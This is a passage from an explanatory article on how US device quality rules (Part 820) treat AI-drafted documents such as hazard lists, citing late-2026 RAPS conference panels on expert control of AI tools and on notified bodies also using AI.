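Part 820 doesn't mention AI. It doesn't require a company to disclose that a model wrote a draft, label the text, save the prompt or spend a minimum amount of time on review. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI, but it concerns AI inside medical devices.

There is a good case for leaving AI out of the rules. A wrong dose limit is equally dangerous whether a model, an intern or a senior engineer wrote it, and rules about documents don't go out of date with each new model. But the signature rules work less well for long lists that a model drafts in a minute than for documents that people spent days writing and discussing.

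Companies can fill the gap themselves. A manufacturer could require a source and a named reviewer for every AI-drafted hazard, and inspectors could then hold it to that procedure. But a company that writes a strict procedure and sometimes breaks it is easier to cite than one that never wrote it, so a short procedure that staff follow every time is safer.

### Industry views in late 2026

The Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS) held a conference on AI in regulatory work in Barcelona on 5 and 6 November 2026. Speakers said specialised AI tools can save device companies time and money but depend on subject matter experts being in control, according to RAPS's *Experts*. Another panel recommended managing the tools according to risk throughout their use and looking for problems beyond initial validation, according to *AI in regulatory*. This is good advice when a supplier can change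 a tool at any time.

A third panel warned against overreliance and called for a simpler European framework for AI in healthcare products, according to RAPS's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy*. Experts in RAPS's *AI won’t erase jobs, but regulatory professionals need to be vigilant* said professionals are responsible for understanding the limits of the tools they use.

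These opinions come from people who work with regulators, and they mostly concern regulatory work rather than the choice of a syringe. They agree with the Purolea letter that an expert must be in control, but a company can't learn from that principle how many errors its experts catch.

Some notified bodies, the organisations that check manufacturers, are also using AI. RAPS's *AI for conformity assessments* describes a discussion of its use by both groups. If a manufacturer drafts a hazard list with one model and a notified body screens it with a similar one, both models could miss the same hazard. The nurse who trains patients at home may be the only person in the process who would have thought of it.
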